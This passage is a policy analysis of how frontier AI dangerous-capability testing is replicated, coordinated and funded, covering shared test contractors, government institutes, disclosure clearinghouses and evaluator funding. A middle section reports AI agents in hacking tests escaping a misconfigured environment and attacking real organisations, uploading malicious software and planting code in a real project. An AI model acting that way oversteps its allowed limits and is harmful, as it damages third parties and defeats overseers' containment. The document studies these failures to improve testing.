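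Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could switch freely between the three companies' products, so the trial could not show whether one company's model helped more than another's. GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. The METR post points out that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place, but OpenAI could not have used this design to decide whether to release GPT-5.

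New trials will still be necessary as models improve. SecureBio expects researchers to repeat uplift studies perhaps once a year, while the METR post proposes trials about twice a year, with cheaper benchmarks for each release in between. SecureBio suggests using the trials to improve the benchmarks. If participants often failed because a model gave them wrong advice at some step, evaluators can write questions about that step and see whether a newer model answers them correctly. If six developers split the cost of two trials a year at $1.9 million each, each would pay about $630,000 a year.

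### When a second test is worth its price

Suppose a test misses a dangerous capability 30% of the time. If a second test has the same miss rate and its misses are independent of the first's, the chance that both miss is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

Tests often fail for the same reason, however. Two teams may both give a model too few tokens to finish a hacking task, or both write questions about a step in virology that isn't the one where novices really get stuck. Suppose a shared blind spot like this accounts for half of the misses, so that it hides the danger from both tests 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, each test still misses for its own reasons with probability *q*. To keep each test's total at 30%,

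0.15 + 0.85 × *q* = 0.30, which gives *q* ≈ 0.176

The chance that both miss is then 0.15 + 0.85 × *q*², or about 18%. A third test with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 15.5%, and no number of such tests could bring it below 15%.

To see whether a second test is worth buying, suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and that catching it is worth $30 million to everyone affected. As in the earlier example, building a new method costs $500,000 and running an existing one costs $1,000.

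| Second test | Misses shared with the first test | Chance that both miss | Value of the second test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method, independent of the first | None | 9% | $630,000 | $500,000 |
| New method with some of the same assumptions | Half | 18% | $370,000 | $500,000 |
| Same method, run again by other people | 90% | 27% | $86,000 | $1,000 |

Building a second method is worthwhile here only if it is independent enough of the first. Running the same method again catches few extra dangers, mostly those the first team missed through a mistake in running the test, but it is cheap enough to be worth doing even if staff time raised the cost to $20,000.

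The answer changes if the developer considers only its own benefit. If it receives a tenth of the total, the independent test is worth $63,000 to it and costs $500,000, so it won't build one. It would still rerun the old test, which is worth $8,600 to it and costs $1,000. Developers left to themselves will therefore tend to pay for rerunning old tests, even though this kind of repetition finds the least.

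AI developers' formal commitments to third-party replication can also be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% on this measure. OpenAI promised to work with outside evaluators when it thought a release needed deeper testing, but did not explicitly commit to having anyone replicate its evaluations.

The calculation leaves out false alarms. If each test wrongly reports a danger in 5% of safe models, at least one of two independent tests will do so in almost 10% of them. For a developer that delays after every alarm, a second test will cost more than the table shows.

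Duplicate tests provide a second check only when they run on the same model. If OpenAI and Anthropic each build a virology test in secret and run it only on their own models, the field pays to develop two tests but each model gets only one. If each company's test also ran on the other's model, both models would get two fairly independent tests for little more than the cost of the extra runs. Neither company would want to hand its questions to a rival, but both could give them to a third-party evaluator with access to both models.

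### A contractor that four developers shared

In 2026, one faulty test environment at Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, affected at least four developers. According to The Indian Express's *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, Irregular has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single scenario, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's checks missed that the company's name matched a real website. The environment also had unintended internet access, so in a few runs models attacked the real site. Irregular says this happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, and that this made the attacks hard to detect.

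| Developer | What its models did | When it learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations, beginning in April | Late July, through its own audit | July 30 |
| OpenAI | Compromised a website with the same name as the test's target | Late July, according to Irregular | By August 7 |
| Meta | Hacked an outside service | Late July, according to Irregular | First week of August |
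| Google | Broke into three companies' systems in May | Late July, according to Irregular | September 18 |

The dates come mainly from three press reports. *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson) reports that Anthropic found its breaches only when it audited its hacking tests after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) describes the disclosures by OpenAI and Meta. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) covers Google's and reports Irregular's statement that it told the relevant developers in late July.

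None of these accounts mentions a developer privately warning another. One may have done so without announcing it, but the known warnings came from Irregular and from public disclosures. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with Irregular, led Anthropic to search its logs. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which its models had attacked real systems. The earliest breaches had gone unnoticed for about three months.

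Irregular informed its clients before it informed the public. On August 7, it declined to tell Martin whether any other clients were affected, although by its own account it had already told the relevant developers. It wrote that it had waited to publish its report until all relevant customers had commented publicly. The Blaze dates that report to August 14, but Google's breaches became public five weeks later, so Irregular may have added the statement about timing afterwards. In any case, other evaluators with similar test environments had to wait for information that could have helped them check their own.

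Irregular describes all the disclosures as one issue rather than separate incidents, which is reasonable for the cause but less so for the consequences. Anthropic's three incidents differed a good deal. In one, a model broke into the real company that shared the fictional company's name. In another, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and it ran on 15 real systems. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 systems before it broke into one. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound like one.

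Because the developers disclosed the breaches separately, readers could also mistake one fault for four independent pieces of evidence about AI models. If one breach should triple a reader's odds that current models are hard to contain, four independent breaches should multiply those odds by 81, but four with the same cause should multiply them by not much more than three. Constantin makes a similar distinction between four laboratories losing control of their models and one supplier misconfiguring its tests.

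The incidents don't prove that every developer should build its own test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a separate test, and Martin reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 planted malicious code in a real software project during an AISI test that allowed internet access. Separate environments would probably contain more mistakes, since more teams would be learning the same lessons, but one mistake would be less likely to affect everyone at once. The failure at Irregular was in containing the models, not in measuring their abilities, so the incidents show how a fault spreads through a shared supplier but are weaker evidence that its clients would all miss the same dangerous capability.

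A developer can use a shared supplier for the expensive part of a test and still pay someone else to check the parts most likely to fail. At Irregular, a second team could have looked up the fictional company's name, tried to reach the internet from inside the environment and read a sample of the logs for much less than building another scenario would have cost.

Irregular recommends clearer ways for organisations to share information about unexpected problems, including a framework, agreed in advance, for sharing evidence such as transcripts. Its contracts could also require it to tell every client about a fault in a shared environment within a few days, without naming the client whose tests revealed it. Such a warning would reveal almost nothing about anyone's model, so there would be little commercial reason to keep it secret.

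## Does any body decide who tests what?

Developers that choose their tests separately can duplicate one test and leave another danger untested, even if none of them makes a mistake. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed a simple version of this problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a burdensome job. Each member would do it if nobody else would, but would rather leave it to somebody else.

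### Gaps and overlaps at the same time

Suppose five developers each gain *b* if someone builds a test for a particular danger and shares it. Building the test costs 0.4*b*, so it would be worthwhile even for one developer acting alone. The five decide at the same time, without knowing one another's plans.

If one developer were certain to build the test, the other four would have no reason to. There are therefore five stable outcomes, one for each possible builder, but the developers have no way to know which to expect. Since the developers are identical, game theorists look for a *symmetric equilibrium*, in which every developer builds with the same probability, *p*, and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

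A developer will leave the choice to chance only if building and waiting are worth the same to it. Building is worth *b* − 0.4*b*, or 0.6*b*. Waiting is worth *b* unless the other four also wait, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁴. So

0.6*b* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)⁴]

which gives (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.4 and *p* ≈ 0.20. The chance that all five wait is (1 − *p*)⁵, or about 32%. Exactly one developer builds the test 41% of the time, and two or more build it the remaining 27%.

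If the five face ten such dangers, they will build about ten tests in total, enough to cover each danger once. But on average three dangers will have no test and almost three will have two or more, a shortage that someone who only counted the tests would not notice.

Gaps reduce the group's expected gain far more than overlaps do. If exactly one developer built the test, the group would gain 5*b* − 0.4*b*, or 4.6*b*. In the symmetric equilibrium each developer expects 0.6*b*, so the group expects only 3*b*. More than nine-tenths of the 1.6*b* shortfall comes from the cases where nobody builds the test.

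More developers make a gap more likely. With *n* developers the condition becomes (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) = 0.4, and the chance that nobody builds is 0.4^(*n*/(*n*−1)). As *n* grows, the exponent falls towards 1 and the chance rises towards 40%.

| Developers | Chance that each builds | Nobody builds | Exactly one builds | Two or more build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% | 41% | 27% |
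| 10 | 10% | 36% | 39% | 25% |
| 50 | 2% | 39% | 37% | 24% |

A trusted outsider could fix this without any power to punish or pay. Suppose it announces that developer C should build the test, and everyone believes that the others will comply. C then gains 0.6*b* by building and nothing by refusing, so it builds. C's expected payoff is the same as before, while each of the other four now gets *b* instead of 0.6*b*.

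Naming a developer to run a test is not enough when the test costs more than any one developer gains from it. If the test cost 1.5*b*, for example, and C were named, C would not run it unless somebody also paid or compelled it to.

Real developers know more about one another than the model assumes. They read each other's system cards, and the largest may have enough at stake to build a test whatever the others do. But system cards appear after the tests are finished, so a developer that waits to see what its rivals publish may avoid a gap in testing but will delay its own. The model also applies only to methods that the builder shares.

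Outside evaluators face a similar dilemma, and they can also get in each other's way. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that testers often share a single connection to an unreleased model, with a cap on usage. Suppose the cap allows ten long hacking attempts before release. Two testers measuring hacking get five attempts each, and a third who wants to study virology may get almost no access.

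### The bodies that might do it

Five bodies could plausibly decide who tests what, or at least help others to decide.

| Body | Main job | Money | Access to models | Power to assign work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Tests models for the British government | Roughly $80 million a year | Voluntary, except for models anyone can download | Over its own staff and contractors |
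| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed | Tests models and develops measurement methods | $10 million a year | Voluntary agreements with five developers | Over its own staff and partners |
| EU AI Office | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act | From the EU budget | Can demand it by law | Can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so |
| International network of institutes | Compares methods and runs joint tests | Members cover their own work | Whatever its members have | None |
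| AI Evaluator Forum | Agrees common terms for third-party evaluators | Members raise their own | Whatever each member negotiates | None |

AISI has the most practical influence of the five because it can pay for tests that nobody else has built, such as its simulated attacks on infrastructure. The budget figure in the table is approximate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American center's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. But no British law requires developers to give AISI access, and AISI can't tell OpenAI to build a virology test so that Google doesn't have to.

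CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, lists CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, but none with Meta. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

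CAISSI's director lost the job in April within days of being hired, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also serves as acting director. By August Congress was asking why CAISSI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office.

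Before it stopped, CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. All three are Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so CAISI needed no permission to test them. The Wilson Center adds that the public record doesn't yet show how other agencies use these findings.

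A separate American arrangement covers hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2, 2026, directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not let the government require this access, and it explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It does not cover tests for biological weapons.

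CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it. Developers and outside evaluators who haven't seen it can't use it to work out which hacking tests the government will run and which they should run themselves.

In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force", headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in technology. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects as including biosecurity, energy, the water supply and standards for advanced models, and reports that its charter proposes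 examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches to the government.

So far the Force has not changed who tests what. It coordinates federal agencies, and Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that its recommendations on responding to incidents are to rely on agencies' existing powers. None of the reports on its charter mentions a testing budget or the power to direct developers. The Force's own report could recommend a body to assign tests, but Trump has resisted tighter regulation, and Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high".

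The White House accord of September doesn't settle who tests what either. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. Each company makes them about its own models, so all six could keep them and still build the same tests.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger legal powers over developers than the other four. It also buys evaluation work. A 2025 Commission tender modestly divided up the field by inviting bids for technical help in separate lots, including one for chemical and biological risks and another for hacking. But the Office's legal powers concern whether each developer has assessed its own model properly, and don't let it order one developer to build a test for the others.

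Eleven jurisdictions, including the EU, India and Singapore, have an AI safety institute or something similar, according to the OECD post. Many belong to an international network that first met in November 2024. Its members can agree to divide work, and Korea and Singapore recently worked together to test whether AI agents leak data. But every member could also leave a test to the others. If eleven institutes faced the volunteer's dilemma with the same costs and benefits as the developers above, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them built the test.

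The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of third-party evaluators, has published a standard for the access, independence and transparency that an outside evaluation needs. If its members all insist on the same terms, a developer can't easily get looser ones by choosing a different member. Each member still chooses its own projects, though. Since outside evaluators are few, the Forum might be a good place to find out who is already working on what.

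### Methods that institutes already provide

Institutes can reduce duplication without assigning tests to anyone, by sharing the tools they build. AISI publishes Inspect, free software for testing language models. A tester supplies the tasks, the way the model should attempt them and the scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and records what the model did. Evaluators that use Inspect don't have to write this software themselves, and they can repeat each other's tests more easily.

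Test questions are harder to provide in this way because publication can ruin them. In July 2026 NIST announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will grade models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers can then submit models to the same test without having the questions. This makes the platform a club good that a government runs.

CAISSI's first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI works on a similar principle. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could serve peaceful or harmful purposes. Experts curated the questions and PhD-level reviewers checked them. The roughly 30 models Scale tested answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

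DualChem also found that models usually answered questions even when they recognised a possible harmful use, a result that a simple knowledge test would have missed. The researchers expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the models' answers didn't follow that pattern. Every developer can use this finding to check its own safeguards without writing the 600 chemistry questions behind it. However, the test doesn't measure how much a novice would achieve in a laboratory, and its accuracy figures come from the company that built it.

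OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. The request may be entirely public-spirited, but free-riding theory would also predict it from a developer that only wanted taxpayers to pay for tests it would otherwise have to build.

### What an assigning body would need

A body that assigned tests would first need to know which tests exist and which are under way. With five leading models and four dangers, there are 20 combinations. For each one, the body would need to know who has tested it, with what method, how hard they tried and when, because a model needs retesting after a major update. It would also need to learn about new models early. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, wrote on X that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal testing, in which case a test shortly before release comes too late.

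Developers would be reluctant to reveal this information to competitors, but the body would not need to pass it on. A developer could tell the body in confidence that it planned to test whether models help people grow cells, and the body could reply that somebody else was building such a test but nobody was covering a later step. The developer would learn almost nothing about its rivals' models. The body would need good security, since its register would show an attacker which dangers nobody had tested.

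An announcement won't persuade anyone to volunteer for the expensive tests, so those need funding. CAISI's whole annual allocation is $10 million, and two trials a year on the scale of Hong and colleagues' study of novices in the laboratory would cost $3.8 million. Hacking tests can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked him for a harder version of a popular benchmark, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments, so ten would cost up to $1 million. An agency such as the NSA may already know of suitable flaws, which is an argument for giving this kind of test to a government.

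A body with the authority to make testing a condition of releasing a model might need less funding of its own, because it could also require developers to share the cost. Without that authority, it could ask developers to grant longer testing periods only to evaluators that had registered their plans. If developers agreed, evaluators would have a reason to register, but this would give developers even more control over who tests their models.

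*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommends a stronger version of the American center, with special hiring powers, competitive pay, sustained funding and secure computers for work with proprietary models and national security data. The center would evaluate models, respond to emergencies and carry out research. The recommended resources are reasonable requirements for a good tester, but they don't ensure that it would know what others are testing. A small office with a register and a grants budget might do more to close the gaps than a large laboratory that chose its own projects.

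### The Oxford proposal for sorting tests

The most detailed scheme for dividing up the work comes from a group convened at Oxford. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, start from the observation that developers have the best expertise but also a conflict of interest when they build tests for their own products. Outside evaluators have a milder version of the conflict if they depend on developers for income. The paper compares four ways of building a test:

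- A government institute builds it alone, which protects classified information and keeps the work independent but uses a lot of public resources.
- An institute builds it jointly with hired experts. This brings in specialist knowledge, at the price of more coordination.
- An institute, foundation or developer funds a third party to build it. This encourages new ideas and replication, but the funder has less control over quality.
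- A developer builds it, voluntarily or because the law says so. This is often the cheapest way, with the greatest conflict of interest.

The paper uses nine criteria to choose between them. Some concern the danger, including the expertise required, whether the work involves classified information, how urgent the test is, and how strong the builder's own incentive is to prevent the harm. Others concern the method, including how much access to the model it requires, its cost, the technical skills needed, and how easily an outsider can verify that the finished test works.

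Decision-makers first identify who can build the test, then ask which of them is most suitable. They consider who would be quickest and who is independent enough. If the quickest candidate has a conflict of interest, they also consider whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

Thurnherr and colleagues give three examples of who should run which tests. They would have government institutes test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using deep access to the model and possibly classified data. For uplift studies that use unclassified biology, they would have public bodies fund several third parties and perhaps also require developers to build some tests that outsiders can verify. They recommend the same for hacking tests that need only ordinary access to the model.

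The criteria are sensible, but the results depend on estimates that can be badly wrong. Thurnherr and colleagues assumed that an uplift study would be relatively cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process, but Hong and colleagues' trial was neither cheap nor quick. With an accurate cost estimate, the cost criterion would rule out many small evaluators and strengthen the case for a shared study. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that some of their criteria depend on understudied questions and that the answers will change.

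Two of the three examples also end with "fund third parties", which specifies the type of organisation that should build a test but not which one. If SecureBio and two other evaluators are all suitable, the volunteer's dilemma returns unless the funder picks one. The scheme therefore works best for a body that already has money to spend, and it covers who builds a test more fully than who runs it on each new model. Some of the scheme's many contributors worked for organisations that could benefit from the recommendations, including SecureBio, Apollo Research and AISI. Their agreement that institutes should fund third parties is therefore less surprising than it might look, though this doesn't make the advice wrong.

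The proposal also includes ways to improve coordination without assigning individual tests. Public bodies could accredit evaluators, publish guidelines on which tests they expect, and negotiate evaluators' access with developers. They could also ask developers to register internal tests in advance, which would give an assigning body much of the information it needs and make it harder for a developer to hide a test that went badly. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments could also specialise, with institutes in countries that host leading developers running the tests that need the deepest access.

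### A clearinghouse for warnings

A different proposal would coordinate what happens after a test finds a dual-use capability, meaning one that could help defenders or do serious harm. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) borrow from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover a software flaw often tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public.

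The clearinghouse has three parts. *Finders*, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. A *coordinator*, which the proposal would place in the US government, sorts the reports and passes on the important ones. *Defenders*, including government agencies and AI companies, then prepare countermeasures. For example, if a developer finds before release that its model can break into the software that runs power stations, the operators could use the model to find and fix the flaws first.

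O'Brien and colleagues identify four gaps that make this difficult. The tests are unreliable, finders have reasons not to report, the American reporting system of the time limited what the government could do with the information, and no one is clearly responsible for some of the newer risks. They propose remedies for the last three and assume that good tests exist. Many of the experts they interviewed independently complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague, which could lead developers to report too much to protect themselves, or too little because they weren't sure the law would protect a particular report.

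The clearinghouse would not decide who tests what, but its records could show where tests are missing if developers had to report tests that found nothing as well as warnings. Suppose the coordinator receives only warnings, and they cover four of 20 combinations of model and danger. It can't tell whether the other 16 are safe or untested. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* comes closer to requiring such reports. It would make the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security the coordinator and have Congress require developers of advanced models to report their evaluation results.

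The June 2026 executive order created a clearinghouse under the Treasury to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes with companies that volunteer. Under the order, it must "deconflict" the searches, meaning keep people from getting in each other's way. Dangerous capability evaluations have no body with this kind of assignment. The clearinghouse shows that the US government is willing to coordinate software testing, although agreeing on who scans which program is probably easier than agreeing on who studies which unreleased model.

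A coordinator could also have helped after the incidents at Irregular by telling every other evaluator, within days, to check its own test environments for internet access.

### The case against a single assigner

If a single body decided who tests what, everyone could miss the same danger. Suppose five developers, working independently, each have a 20% chance of recognising a new danger and testing for it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A central body with much better staff might have a 50% chance, so relying on it instead of the developers would make the field less likely to catch the danger. Keeping both would raise the chance to 84%. Real developers read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so the advantage of having five is smaller than calculated here, but it is unlikely to disappear.

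This objection applies strongly to a body that forbids testing outside its plan, but much less to one that only ensures somebody covers each known danger. O'Brien and colleagues describe their clearinghouse as setting a minimum for information sharing, not a limit, and test assignments could work the same way. A central body could even reduce blind spots by paying for a second, independent method, which individual developers have little reason to fund. It would still have to avoid crowding out developers' own tests.

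The American hacking tests show how hard it is to check a body that works in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, which already handle secret government work and don't depend on developers' money, review the assessments. The government would still make the final decision. The review would take time and resources, but it would provide an outside check on the NSA while keeping the questions secret.

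Capture is a more serious worry, and it could come from industry or government. An institute that relies on voluntary access has to keep developers happy, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios about outside evaluators. Critics of CAISI's informal reporting to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit technology companies, while others told the Associated Press that the connection might bring the center more attention and money. Both could be true, and an assigning body that gained money this way might find it harder to assign a test whose result would embarrass its political patron.

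If the body also decided which evaluators received grants, evaluators would have reason to avoid criticising it. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an institute could become a "single point of failure" if its budget fell, and recommend several sources of funding for the wider field. CAISSI, a small agency, has had no permanent leader for months and has stopped publishing. If every other evaluator had been waiting for its instructions, their work would have suffered too.

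Government bodies can also be slow. CAISI and Scale announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first benchmark appeared about 20 months later, in October 2026. Some of that time may have gone to other work, and writing 600 good chemistry questions takes time, but several generations of models came out in between. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that when a danger is urgent and no adequate test exists, whichever capable organisation is fastest should build one.

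An assigning body could limit the delay by making its assignments temporary. If an evaluator told the body it intended to build a test and heard no objection within two weeks, the evaluator could go ahead. If an organisation accepted an assignment but produced nothing within six months, the body could offer the job to someone else. These rules give the body little power, but for the cheaper tests, where the problem is Diekmann's dilemma, everyone only needs to know who has agreed to do the job.

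## Who pays outside evaluators, and would a common fund work better?

Outside evaluators get their money from philanthropists, investors, governments and the developers whose models they test. Several people have proposed a common fund that developers would pay into but not control. How much it would help depends on how much of the evaluators' difficulty comes from money rather than from needing a developer's permission.

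### Where the money comes from

Philanthropic funding is growing quickly, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. According to its *Updates*, METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its 2024 tax filing, in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, records $13.6 million in contributions (99.7% of revenue), no income from fees, and $8.2 million in spending.

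The two fundraising figures that CNBC (2026) reported side by side aren't directly comparable, because a commitment can cover several years, while the filing records a single year's gifts. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) provides a better basis for comparison. It estimated that each of METR's three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, so $71 million would pay for all three at that level for almost five years.

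METR lists the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI among its supporters. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of its funding.

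METR does accept free use of the companies' models, however, which can be worth a lot. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys, along with about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given it. That is about 7% of METR's total spending in 2024.

A few donors supply much of the philanthropic money. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which had given Epoch $8.5 million the year before. Epoch mainly publishes research and benchmarks, so little of this will pay for tests of dangerous abilities. But the ICML paper *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that the same few philanthropic, corporate and government sources recurred among the evaluators named in system cards far more often than chance would produce. If one large foundation changed its priorities,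 several evaluators could lose funding at once.

Investors mostly pay for testing that isn't about dangerous capabilities. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do professional work, raised $40 million in August 2026. Pulse 2.0's *Vals AI Raises $40 Million Series A At $400 Million Valuation* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round. The firm's announcement, *Investing in Vals*, presents Vals as an independent scorekeeper that helps industry decide which AI to adopt. Buyers will pay for that, as Leicht predicted they would for commercial assurance. Inc. Russia lists hacking and biosecurity among the subjects Vals tests, but its core business is law, finance and software, so only part of the $40 million, at most, is money for dangerous capability evaluations.

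Developers pay Vals to test their models. Its chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, compares this to students paying to take the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The comparison is partly fair, since paying for the exam doesn't get a student easier questions. But the examiner doesn't depend on any one student's fee, whereas there are so few large developers that losing one could hurt Vals badly.

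Anthropic also pays directly for some outside testing. CNBC reports that the company will embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards and its models' behaviour, and will cover the cost because the work is urgent. Anthropic said that in the long term funding "should come from pooled or government sources".

Governments spend most of their evaluation money on their own testers. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for independent audits of developers, counts more than 100 technical staff at AISI alone. Some public money reaches outsiders through AISI's support, and METR has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems.

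### A developer's money and a developer's permission

An evaluator can depend on a developer in two ways. It may need the developer's fees, and it may need the developer's permission to test a model that nobody else can reach. Various combinations already exist:

| | Developer can refuse access | Developer cannot refuse access |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | Faculty's staff at Anthropic | Illinois's annual audits, compulsory from 2028 |
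| Somebody else pays | METR's assessments of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models | METR's and AISI's tests of models with downloadable weights |

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says the Illinois audits will apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The audits check whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework, but they don't necessarily test what its models can do.

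METR has refused AI companies' money, but it has still needed their cooperation for most of its published assessments. METR's *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations and labels 19 of them partnerships with a company. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

Suppose publishing a harsh finding would raise an evaluator's chance of losing a developer's cooperation by 20 percentage points. The developer pays the evaluator $2 million a year, and access to its models is worth another $3 million to the evaluator's research. Publishing then has an expected cost of $1 million. If a foundation replaces the developer's fee, the expected cost falls to $600,000, which still leaves more than half of the financial pressure not to publish.

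The figures are invented, but the pressure is real. None of the four companies in METR's pilot was paying METR, yet its need for their goodwill still shaped the process. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues more generally that a rule against linking payment to results is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described this worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?"

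Developers' permission also affects what evaluators can study. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations so far have not included access to developers' live internal systems. A larger grant would not give evaluators that access, but the terms for embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in autumn 2026 may.

There is still a reasonable argument for securing independent funding first. An evaluator that needs next month's fee cannot risk losing a developer's cooperation, but one with several years' funding could turn to another developer's models. Independent funding is also easier to arrange than guaranteed access, because a foundation can provide it without developers' consent.

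### How a grant can replace a developer's own spending

Because of crowding out, outside money may add less testing than it pays for. In the five-developer example, developer A wants a total of $10 million of testing, whoever pays, and covers all of it. If a foundation gives evaluators $3 million, A can cut its own budget to $7 million and still get the total it wants. Testing stays at $10 million, and the foundation has in effect given $3 million to A's shareholders. A grant of $12 million would raise the total to only $12 million, because the first $10 million would replace A's spending.

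In practice, crowding out is probably only partial, because developers still need to test their own models however much funding METR receives. Outside tests also add value because customers and regulators have more reason to believe them than internal tests. And outside evaluators do some work that no developer would have paid for, such as METR's criticism of Anthropic's February risk report.

Evidence from other fields also points to partial crowding out, but the estimates vary widely. In *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, Andreoni (1993) taxed participants in a laboratory game to pay for a shared good and found that their voluntary contributions fell by about 71 cents for each dollar of tax. In *An Accurate Measurement of the Crowd-out Effect*, Kingma (1989) found that donations to American public radio stations fell by about 14 cents for each dollar of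 government support. The foundation's $3 million would add about $0.9 million of testing at Andreoni's rate and about $2.6 million at Kingma's. Neither study involved AI developers, so neither figure should carry over directly.

Grants can also crowd out private gifts because the recipients do less fundraising. *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (Andreoni and Payne, 2011) found that government grants to charities reduced private gifts by about 75% of the grants' value, almost entirely for this reason. An evaluator with a large grant may similarly stop looking for other donors, and so depend on a single funder when the grant ends.

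Grants seem most likely to crowd out developers' own spending when they fund shared methods. SecureBio's virology questions spared two developers the cost of recruiting virologists. If those developers saved the money, a grant for such questions would partly have subsidised them. But it would also have prevented duplication, so the saving isn't a pure loss. If each developer would otherwise have spent $500,000 on its own questions, for example, one $500,000 grant would save them $1 million in total.

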